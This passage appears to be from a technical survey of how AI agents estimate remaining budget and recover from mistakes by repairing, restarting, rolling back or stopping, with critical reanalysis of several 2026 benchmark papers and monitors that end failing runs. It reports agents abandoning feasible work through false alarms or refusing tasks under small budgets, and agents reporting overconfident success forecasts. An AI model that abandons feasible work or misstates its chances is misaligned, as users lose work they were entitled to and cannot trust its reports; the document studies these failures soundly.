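Suppose ten agents each start repairing a mistake. Four succeed, after 3, 4, 6 and 9 steps. Three give up. The step cap stops the other three after 2, 5 and 12 steps of repair. The recovery rate is 40% if the researcher counts those three as failures, and 57% (four out of seven) if the researcher leaves them out. With more steps, anywhere from none to all three of them might have succeeded, so the rate without a cap could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

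Statisticians call such cases censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they have methods that use the partial information. We learn more about long repairs from an agent that was still working after 12 steps of repair than from one that the cap stopped after 2. But the usual methods assume that being cut off is unrelated to a patient's prospects. That assumption probably fails for agents, because those that reach a cap have often already wasted many steps.

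Censoring also makes successful repairs look quicker than they are. A 20-step repair is more likely than a 3-step repair to hit the cap and be left out of the list of successes. The median of 5 steps that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore be too low.

Giving a cut-off run more steps can show whether the agent would have succeeded, but not whether a repair it never tries would work. In one of WorldBench's Italian tasks, the agent had to mark a building case as expired in the current register. It first wrote the entry into an outdated copy and then into the right file, and the run failed because the outdated copy had changed. This happened within the first few steps, so the agent had most of its 30 left. Changing the entry back might not have been enough, because the scorer requires unrelated files to be identical down to the last byte, and saving a spreadsheet can alter the file even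 if every cell has its old value. Unless the agent could restore the original from somewhere, it may have been in a true dead end by step 5. The record doesn't show whether it was, because the agent never tried to undo the edit.

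## Tests of whether agents notice that a task no longer fits

An agent that realises it can't finish within its budget could stop, ask for more or hand the task over. Realising this requires budget awareness, the ability to estimate during a run how much more budget it needs and whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* tests this ability directly. Lin and colleagues (not the group behind the ALFWorld study) recorded runs by five models and then questioned each model about its own runs, turn by turn.

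### Asking at every turn

The agent first does the task without an enforced budget, while the harness records each turn, the resources it used and the final result. Then, for each turn except the last, the same model gets the record up to that point, the amount used so far and a cap. It must give a range for how much more it will need, or answer "impossible". Lin and colleagues ask afterwards because answering uses tokens, which would otherwise count towards the task's total.

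They use four environments:

- **Sokoban**, a puzzle in which the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a small grid, with a cap of 2,500 tokens. It can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner is a true dead end.
- **Search-R1**, in which the agent answers questions by searching for facts, with a cap of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench**, the software-repair tasks, with a cap of 160 turns.
- **Warehouse**, the stock-buying simulation mentioned earlier, in which it manages an electronics distributor's goods and cash for about five months.

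The first three have an internal budget, meaning the tokens that the model itself uses, while Warehouse has an external one.

The five models were Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, and Qwen3-235B. All ran with reasoning set to low or off, so they might do better with more reasoning.

Lin and colleagues score the ranges only on runs that succeeded. If the run really needed *R* more tokens and the model answered with a range from *L* to *H*, the score is

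max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) if *R* lies in the range, and 0 otherwise.

If the run needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because its width equals the number it is meant to predict. A range of 1,050 to 1,100 scores 0 because it excludes 1,000. An answer of "impossible" also scores 0.

For failures they use the F1 score, which combines the share of "impossible" answers that were right with the share of failing cases the model caught. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five models. Some of the published average scores are higher than the formula allows, so the table instead shows how often the ranges contained the true value.

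| | Task success | Range contained the true need | F1 for "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7–56% | 9–46% | 16–80% |
| Search-R1 | 35–76% | 0–37% | 0–31% |
| SWE-bench | 33–72% | 7–44% | 21–52% |
| Warehouse | – | 17–50% | 56–63% |

### Good agents and good forecasters

On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most tasks, Gemini was best at spotting failures, and GPT-5.2's estimated ranges contained the true need most often. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.35 between task success and estimate quality.

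That correlation is a little unreliable. The paper reports the same value for the ranges and for the predictions of success or failure, and it refers to 20 pairs of model and environment, although Warehouse has no success rate. The published figures for the other 15 pairs give about 0.45 on either measure. With so few pairs, the true correlation could be close to zero or above 0.7. Still, an agent's success rate seems to be a poor guide to its budget awareness.

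Half of the Warehouse cases are impossible by design, so a model that always answered "impossible" would get an F1 score of 67%, higher than any of the five models. It would do much worse than all of them on a measure that also counts the feasible cases. On Sokoban, Qwen3 failed 93% of its runs, so always answering "impossible" would have scored about 96%, compared with Qwen3's actual score of 20%.

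Lin and colleagues found that, for all 20 pairs, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports the same bias in coding agents. When asked before they started work, they underestimated both the tokens they would read and the tokens they would write.

On Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple rule that assumes the agent will keep using resources at its average rate so far. The models usually beat the rule for storage space, especially early in a run, but the rule was often just as good for cost.

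Most worryingly, in runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. Predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth. This resembles the late overconfidence in the ALFWorld study.

### What "impossible" means here

Whether those predictions were wrong depends on how the cases were labelled. A case counts as impossible if the recorded run went on to fail or exceed its cap. That run is one sample of the agent's behavior, so it doesn't establish that no completion would have fitted within the cap.

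Suppose an agent solves a certain Sokoban puzzle in half of its attempts, and in the recorded attempt it pushes a box into a corner on turn 6. The agent's answer after turn 2, that it can still finish, is correct because the puzzle is still solvable with most of the budget left. But the test labels every turn of the run "impossible", so it counts the answer as a missed failure. Even a perfect forecaster would match the label only half the time at that turn.

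The labels on successful runs are much more reliable than those on failed runs, because a run that finished within its cap proves that the task could be completed within it. A false alarm is therefore a real error, but an agent that raises no alarm on a failed run may still be right, since the task may have been possible to complete within the cap.

The labels are further from recoverability in two of the environments. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues drew the cash target and the limits after recording the run. The agent had just tried to do well. Had it known its storage limit, it might have bought less stock and stayed within it. On SWE-bench, the cap in the question is a median budget for each model's set of runs. If that is the median of what the runs used, about half of them exceeded it, probably including some that fixed the bug.

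The finding that agents are optimistic has a similar weakness, because it seems to include failed runs. If an agent needs 300 more tokens but uses 1,500 repeating itself, a prediction of 300 counts as too low.

Someone paying for a run may reasonably care whether this agent will succeed, rather than whether an ideal policy could, but failed runs alone are a misleading test of that prediction. A model that gives every run a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated if 70% of them succeed, yet it will appear overconfident on the 30% that fail. Restarting the agent many times from the same turn, as Shen and colleagues do, would give a fairer target. In Sokoban, a puzzle solver could also have identified the positions from which the puzzle can't be solved.

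Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compare successes with failures in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. For 100 coding tasks, they asked a second copy of the agent's model, partway through each run, how likely the run was to succeed.

| | Actual success | Forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
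| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Confidence fell during both successful and failed runs. The average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence dropped more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38). A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would therefore have stopped many runs that were going well. Kaddour and colleagues asked about success in general rather than success within a budget, so an agent might still be better at noticing that it is short of tokens.

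### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues also calculated the effect of having the harness end each run when the model first output "impossible". This would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs and, by their estimate, lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Much of the saving comes from Warehouse, where it ranges from 42% to 91%. It ranges from 7% to 51% on SWE-bench and from 11% to 48% on Sokoban. On Search-R1 it is mostly zero, because the runs are too short for an early stop to save much.

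The loss also varies by environment. GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms on Warehouse, which Lin and colleagues report as 13.8% of 1,279 predictions. That total seems to include the failed runs, since 128 runs with ten predictions each make 1,280. Only 64 of the runs counted as feasible. At ten predictions per run, the 176 false alarms must come from at least 18 of them, so the rule would have ended at least 28% of the feasible Warehouse runs. Those 18 runs are only about 4% of the total across all four environments, which fits the reported loss.

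The results for Sokoban and SWE-bench are more encouraging. Gemini's alarms would have stopped 53 of its 78 failed Sokoban runs and at most one of its 50 successful ones. On SWE-bench, no model raised a false alarm in the 512 predictions sampled for each. These figures suggest that a model's answer of "impossible" deserves attention, though many failures occur without one. False alarms may be rare partly because successful runs tend to end early, so a model that answers "impossible" only when the budget is nearly gone would stop few of them.

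The savings don't account for the tokens needed to ask the question at every turn. The calculation also uses finished recordings, so it can't show how an agent would behave if it had to answer the question while working.

### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an easier version of Sokoban with one box. Before training, it correctly classified 25.5% of a test set that was half possible and half impossible, which is worse than guessing. After training on example answers, it got about 90% right. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the right format. It may instead have learned a shortcut, since the prompt includes the number of tokens used so far, and that number alone may predict failure quite well, as the step count did in ALFWorld.

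Estimating the amount needed was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true amount in 10.5% of feasible cases. Training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised this to 47%, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%.

The 47% that Lin and colleagues describe as a cap depends on how wide the ranges may be. When a version was trained to give very wide ranges, they contained the true value 97% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 183%. On the cost budget in Warehouse, a trained model's ranges contained the true value 79% of the time, with a typical error of 16%.

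Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" to everything, which earned a small but reliable reward. The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward, so a developer would probably have to retrain the estimator for each kind of work.

### When nothing can work

The problem with the labels disappears if the tester knows that a task has no solution. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built 830 database questions that an agent answers by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question has at least two solutions using different functions. In the main test, the harness disables the first correct function that the agent tries, so the agent has to find another solution. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, although the error message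 included an instruction to try a different function.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues removed every possible way to complete the task. Llama 3.3 often stopped before its turns ran out. Qwen 2.5 generally didn't identify the task as impossible and tended to continue, in some runs until it had used all its turns. The two models are similar in size and had similar accuracy on the ordinary questions, so willingness to stop seems to be separate from both.

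Wang and colleagues do not make clear how easily an agent could tell that a task was impossible. Their introduction describes correct functions that return a clear error message, but their analysis describes a library that contains only irrelevant functions. An agent that gets an error from every correct function has much better grounds for giving up than one that hasn't found the right function yet.

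The instructions may also have encouraged persistence. The prompts that Wang and colleagues print tell the agent at each turn to either run more code or stop if it has found a correct solution. They give it no way to report that there is no solution, so an agent that follows them literally will search until it runs out of turns.

When solutions existed, correct runs took fewer turns than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra turns don't help. But harder questions probably take more turns and fail more often, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger budget would help.

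Later tests gave models an explicit way to stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that three strong models could solve and removed the tools that all three had used. Human reviewers judged over 94% of a sample of the resulting tasks to be truly impossible. The models had to decide before starting whether to proceed. GPT-5.5 wrongly proceeded on 23.5% of the tasks and the small Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of wrongly proceeding from 54.6% to 17.5%, but that figure doesn't measure how many possible tasks the planner would refuse.

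*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measures both kinds of error. Its agents recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those came from a single task in which no robot gripper could pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, but mostly because they rarely declared any task impossible.

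All of these tasks are true dead ends. Recognising an effective dead end should be harder, because the agent has to see that a way out exists and judge how long it is. In the shop example, one could ask the agent right after the address mistake whether it can still finish, once with 15 actions left and once with 25. The screen would be the same both times, but the right answer would change from no to yes. Neither *BAGEN* nor *Hell or High Water* makes this comparison.

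### Telling the model what is left

Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a page of developer documentation, describes a way to tell a model how much of its budget remains. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole task, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation. Anthropic intends the model to use the countdown to set priorities and to finish with a summary or progress report instead of being cut off mid-action.

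The countdown includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text, but counts each only once, even though the harness resends the whole history with every request. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks software for security problems. It uses 5,000 tokens in its first request, 6,800 in the second and 7,200 in the third, which leaves 81,000. A new message from the user starts a fresh budget, so, like the charger in the earlier example, it can make room for a repair that no longer fitted.

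The limit is advisory, so the model may exceed it if stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting cuts off any response that gets too long, but it applies to each request, not to the whole task. Other harnesses can use the feature too. Docker's *Anthropic*, a manual page for its agent software, explains how to pass a task budget to the model.

The countdown can also be wrong. If the harness shortens the history itself, Anthropic's servers can't determine how much the agent had already used, so the harness has to supply the remaining amount. According to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, if the harness keeps lowering the remaining amount while also resending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes earlier than it needs to.

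That version also warned about budgets that are clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. The model may then refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early with a partial result. This suggests that Claude models can notice a gross mismatch between a task and its budget, at least at the start. A badly chosen budget can also make an agent abandon work it could have finished. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget that covers 99% of them.

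Anthropic's documentation does not measure whether the countdown leads to more finished tasks, better repairs or earlier stops. Liu and colleagues found gains with their Budget Tracker, which suggests that this kind of information can help. But the tracker displayed tool calls instead of tokens, and those results provide little evidence of how well Claude models use Anthropic's countdown.

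## Trials of stopping, restarting and rolling back within a budget

An agent that runs into trouble can continue, restart, return to a saved state, hand over to a stronger model or stop. Every option except stopping has a chance of success and uses some of the remaining budget. Several trials have compared these options, but most didn't give the competing systems the same total budget, so their results are hard to apply to an agent with a fixed budget.

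### What each option costs

Suppose a task takes 60 steps, the cap is 100, and the harness saves the state after the first 15 steps. The agent then makes a mistake. Repairing it takes 10 steps, no matter when the agent notices it, while returning to the saved state takes 2. Either way, 45 steps of work remain.

| Option | Steps needed | Last step after which it still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the mistake and continue | 55 | 45 |
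| Start afresh | 60 | 40 |
| Return to the saved state | 47 | 53 |

After step 40, a restart no longer fits the budget, but a rollback does through step 53. From step 54 on, the agent is in an effective dead end, and stopping at least saves the remaining steps.

As in the shop example, handing over to a stronger model doesn't reduce the number of steps. If the budget is money and the stronger model costs five times as much per step, the 55 steps needed to repair the mistake and continue cost as much as 275 of the original model's, nearly three times the whole budget.

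The best option also depends on each option's chance of success. The prefix value is the probability that continuing succeeds, and the restart value is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining budget. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 for continuing, 0.7 for restarting and 0.6 for rolling back, as long as the option fits within the remaining budget. If unused steps are worthless, the agent should restart up to step 40 and roll back after that until step 53. If it can use spare steps on other tasks, rolling back may be better from the beginning, because it takes about 78 steps per success (47/0.6), while restarting takes about 86.

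Trying one option can also rule out another. An agent that starts a 10-step repair at step 20 can still restart if the repair fails, because it has 70 steps left. If it starts the same repair at step 35, failure leaves 55 steps, too few for a restart but enough for a rollback.

### Stopping a run and starting again

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor a coding agent and end runs that seem likely to fail. From step 20 on, this monitor reads the task and the agent's recent steps and estimates the risk of failure. The tester sets the monitor's alarm threshold by choosing what share of the runs that would have succeeded it may stop.

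The agents ran five times on each of 100 test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a cap of 100 steps. An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% without the monitor. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule that only counts steps.

The published percentages imply that the monitor stopped 67 of the 500 runs, including 16 that would have succeeded. Without a second attempt, the success rate would fall to 63.4%, but the agent would use about 16% fewer tokens per solved task. As with early stopping in *BAGEN*, this is useful mainly if the saved tokens can go to other tasks.

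With a target of 25%, the monitor stopped 194 runs. Of these, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues then compared two kinds of second attempt by the same model. In a cold restart, the agent keeps nothing from the first run. In the other method, the agent also starts with an empty history, but it can inspect and apply the first run's code changes.

| | Failures rescued, of 114 | Successes lost, of 80 | Final success rate | Extra tokens |
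|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the old changes available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

The cold restart gained almost nothing because it lost nearly as many runs as it rescued. A restart that rescues a share *r* of the would-be failures and loses a share *l* of the would-be successes breaks even when a fraction *l*/(*r* + *l*) of the alarms is correct. Here the break-even point was 58%, and 59% of the alarms were correct.

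Each second attempt got a fresh allowance of 100 steps, so these results don't show recovery within a single budget. An agent that the monitor stopped at step 70 could use 170 steps in total. The total token budgets were also unequal, and the trial has no baseline in which the original agent simply got 44% more tokens.

Each additional solved task took as many tokens as about 8.4 ordinary runs, whereas the agent without the monitor needed 1.5 runs per solved task. With a 10% target, each additional solved task took about 9.5 runs' worth of tokens, although Wang and colleagues describe that setting as more efficient.

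Part of the gain came from letting the first run continue briefly after an alarm. The harness normally waits until the agent has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another before saving the changes. When it saved them immediately, the number of lost successes rose from 7 to 15.

### Repairing, replanning or paying for a stronger model

*CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what to do when a cheap model's first program fails. The cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, can repair the program using the error message or write a new one from a different plan, or the stronger GPT-5.4 can take over. He, Cheng and colleagues trained another small model, the router, to choose one of these three actions for each failure, and tested it on 360 failures.

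| Policy | Failures solved | Price per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 27.5% | $1.24 |
| Always write a new program | 45.3% | $1.59 |
| Always use the stronger model | 68.6% | $7.22 |
| Router, lower budget | 71.7% | $2.56 |
| Router, no penalty on price | 81.7% | $5.51 |

The stronger model isn't always the better choice. Of 720 failures, including those used to set the budget, 28% were solved only by the cheap model and 45% only by the stronger one. On the lower budget, the router therefore solved slightly more failures than the stronger model alone, at about a third of the price.

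The budget limits the average price over many failures. The router scores every action and subtracts λ times the action's price. He et al. choose the penalty λ so that the expected price stays within the budget. A single failure can still cost far more than the average, so this method doesn't guarantee that a repair fits within what is left of a particular run's budget.

The success rates are also higher than a user should expect, because He and colleagues kept only failures that at least one of the three actions had solved. In the original collection, the first attempt failed on about half of the roughly 27,300 problems, and none of the three actions solved about 60% of those failures. The router has no option to stop, so in ordinary use it would also use some of its budget on an attempt at each of these unsolved problems.

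The router can also make only one choice per failure. A simple alternative is to write a new program with the cheap model and call the stronger model only if that fails. On the test failures, this would cost about $5.54 per 1,000 and solve roughly 90%, judging by how the successes overlap. That looks better than the router without a penalty, which costs almost the same. On failures that nothing solves, however, both attempts would always be needed, at a cost of $8.81 per 1,000.

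### The price of deciding

Choosing among the options also uses budget. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a controller that directs other copies of the model, called workers. In each cycle, the controller reviews progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and instructs the workers. It can also start over or stop.

If *b* is the number of model calls left, and a cycle uses *c* calls for control and *w* for work, then

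*b*(*t* + 1) = *b*(*t*) − *c*(*t*) − *w*(*t*).

The baseline used the same workers but made each control decision in a single call, based on the full history. Both systems got the same nominal budget. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read, the budgets were 400, 800 and 1,200 calls.

With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the elaborate controller scored 56.6% and the baseline 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the controller scored 67.2% and the baseline 65.3%. A plausible reason for the reversal is the controller's overhead. Each cycle has four stages, so ten cycles take at least 40 control calls, which is a tenth of the small budget but a thirtieth of the large one.

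The controller and the baseline had equal budgets but used different shares of them. With GPT-5.5 and 1,200 calls, the controller scored 71.5% and the baseline 63.7%, but the baseline used only about 18% of its budget. Across the three models tested, the controller used roughly 89% to 101% of its budget, and it could go over because workers may finish their assignments after the budget runs out. For GPT-5.5, the controller's advantage therefore seems to come partly from continuing to work when the baseline would have stopped. Dahal and colleagues also note that calls vary in length, so the same number of calls can use very different numbers of tokens.

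### Returning to a saved state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. The agent requests a list of saved states, then picks one and writes a note about the failed attempt. This takes two tool calls, close to the 2 steps in the example. The harness restores the project files and the agent's history and adds the note, and the agent continues without repeating the earlier steps.

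The trials used MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each, and Terminal-Bench 2.0. After a failed submission on MettleBench, the agent learns which requirement it failed first. One baseline continues from its current state, while the other resets everything and starts again with a record of its earlier failures.

| | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
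|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Roll back | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

The three methods didn't have equal total budgets, because Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps, tokens or time. A run ended when it succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. An agent that kept failing at different requirements could therefore continue for a long time. On one assignment, the restarting agent made 26 attempts without succeeding.

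The advantage of rolling back also appeared late. All methods improved quickly at first, and their results diverged only after runs began to fail repeatedly. Rolling back helped only modestly on the third of MettleBench assignments with the shortest ordinary runs. A tight budget cap might therefore remove much of the benefit.

For a more direct comparison, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed under the five-submission rule and gave each a second chance from the same state. Again, neither group had a cap on steps. Agents that continued completed four of the runs (8%), and agents that could roll back completed 30%. The four successes from continuing show that the stopping rule had ended some runs that the agent could still complete.

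*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imposed the same interaction budget on every method. In its system, a reviewer built on the same model as the agent checks the run at intervals or when the agent asks to go back. A request uses one step, even if the reviewer refuses it. If the reviewer agrees, the system tries to choose the latest saved state that avoids the problem, to preserve as much finished work as possible.

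On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the system with DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.8% of tasks, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary agent and 53.5% for an earlier rollback method. The earlier method rolled back about three times per task, while the new system did so 0.9 times on average. Under a shared cap, frequent rollbacks may leave too few steps to finish the task.

The equal step cap doesn't count all of the new system's model calls. The system averaged 42.4 steps per ScienceWorld task, but it also made about ten extra calls to review the run, choose a saved state and write notes. An ordinary agent doesn't make those calls, so a budget in tokens or money would narrow the new system's advantage.

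In one of nine comparisons, the system scored 2 percentage points lower than a method that keeps only written lessons. Yu and colleagues blame this partly on the 24-step cap, which left few steps for exploring after a rollback. That is plausible, but the gap appears to amount to only about three questions.

### What the saved state adds and what the lesson adds

A rollback can help in two ways. Restoring the state removes the damage, which can shorten the path to success. In the example, it reduces the shortest completion from 55 steps to 47. Remembering why the last attempt failed makes the agent more likely to find the shortest completion, but doesn't reduce its length, which already assumes perfect choices.

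Yu and colleagues separated the two on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3:

| | Success rate | Average steps | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written lesson only | 70.5% | 36.5 | 8.1 |
| Restored state only | 69.4% | 46.7 | 11.8 |
| Both | 76.8% | 42.4 | 9.9 |

The lesson alone added 2.6 percentage points to the ordinary agent's 67.9%, and the restored state alone added 1.5. Together they added 8.9, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense if an agent with only the restored state repeats its mistake, while one with only the lesson still has to deal with the damage.

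Adding the lesson to a rollback also shortened the average run by about 4 steps, while adding the rollback to a lesson lengthened it by about 6. Rolling back may still save steps when the damage is large, but on average this system used more of its step budget to get a higher success rate.

Zhuang and colleagues got a stronger result in an ablation that removed one part at a time. The full system solved 87.8% of the MettleBench assignments. It solved 43.9% without restored files and 51.2% without the note, both worse than the 62.2% for simply continuing. The stopping rule may explain some of this, because an agent that goes back and repeats the same failure soon reaches five failures in a row.

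When they restored the files but left the full history in place, success fell to 65.9%. Too much memory can therefore also be a problem. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of a stopped run tied the new attempt to the old run's faulty reasoning, so they gave the new attempt the code changes instead. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models did better when they started over without seeing their failed programs than when they tried to repair them. Those tasks were short programming exercises, so a fresh attempt had little work to redo.

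### Whether these methods make errors recoverable

Rollback can let an agent recover from an error it couldn't fix by continuing. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' assignments, an agent had to repair a software library and preserve six deliberately malformed test files. It ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. The agent that continued without rollback could imitate the files but not reproduce their exact contents, and it met nine of ten requirements. The agent with rollback returned to the point just before the command, kept its finished repairs and met all ten.

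Rollback works only if the harness saved the right state and can restore everything that matters. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace, but it can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service, however much budget remains.

Restoring the state also doesn't restore the steps already used. Suppose the mistake in the example had destroyed a file that the agent couldn't recreate. Without a saved copy, the agent could recover only by restarting, which would fit within the budget until step 40. The rollback extends that deadline to step 53. At step 54, the saved state is still there, but the agent has 46 steps left and needs 47. The second attempts in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* avoid this problem only because each comes with a new budget.

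A warning, a written lesson or a better choice of action can still raise an agent's chance of success if the remaining budget is enough to finish the task. But the same intervention can harm a run that didn't need it. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 during the run raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 percentage points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B agent by 3.2 points.

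Agents can also raise false alarms themselves. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a tool fault that lasted only two calls led coding agents to escalate the problem in ten of 816 runs. All ten delivered empty patches and failed, though a repair was still possible. These runs came from two models, and in each the file editor was the first tool to fail. In 14 other runs with the same models and the same first tool failure, the agents continued.

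Under a single cap, a false alarm can be worse than a missed failure. Suppose the agent in the example makes no lasting mistake but wastes some steps, and at step 50 has 10 steps of work left. It has 50 steps remaining, so its slack is 40. If a monitor wrongly sends it back to the state saved after step 15, it needs 47 steps to finish, and its slack falls to 3. If the monitor orders a restart, the agent needs 60 steps, which is more than it has left, so the restart is the first fatal step.
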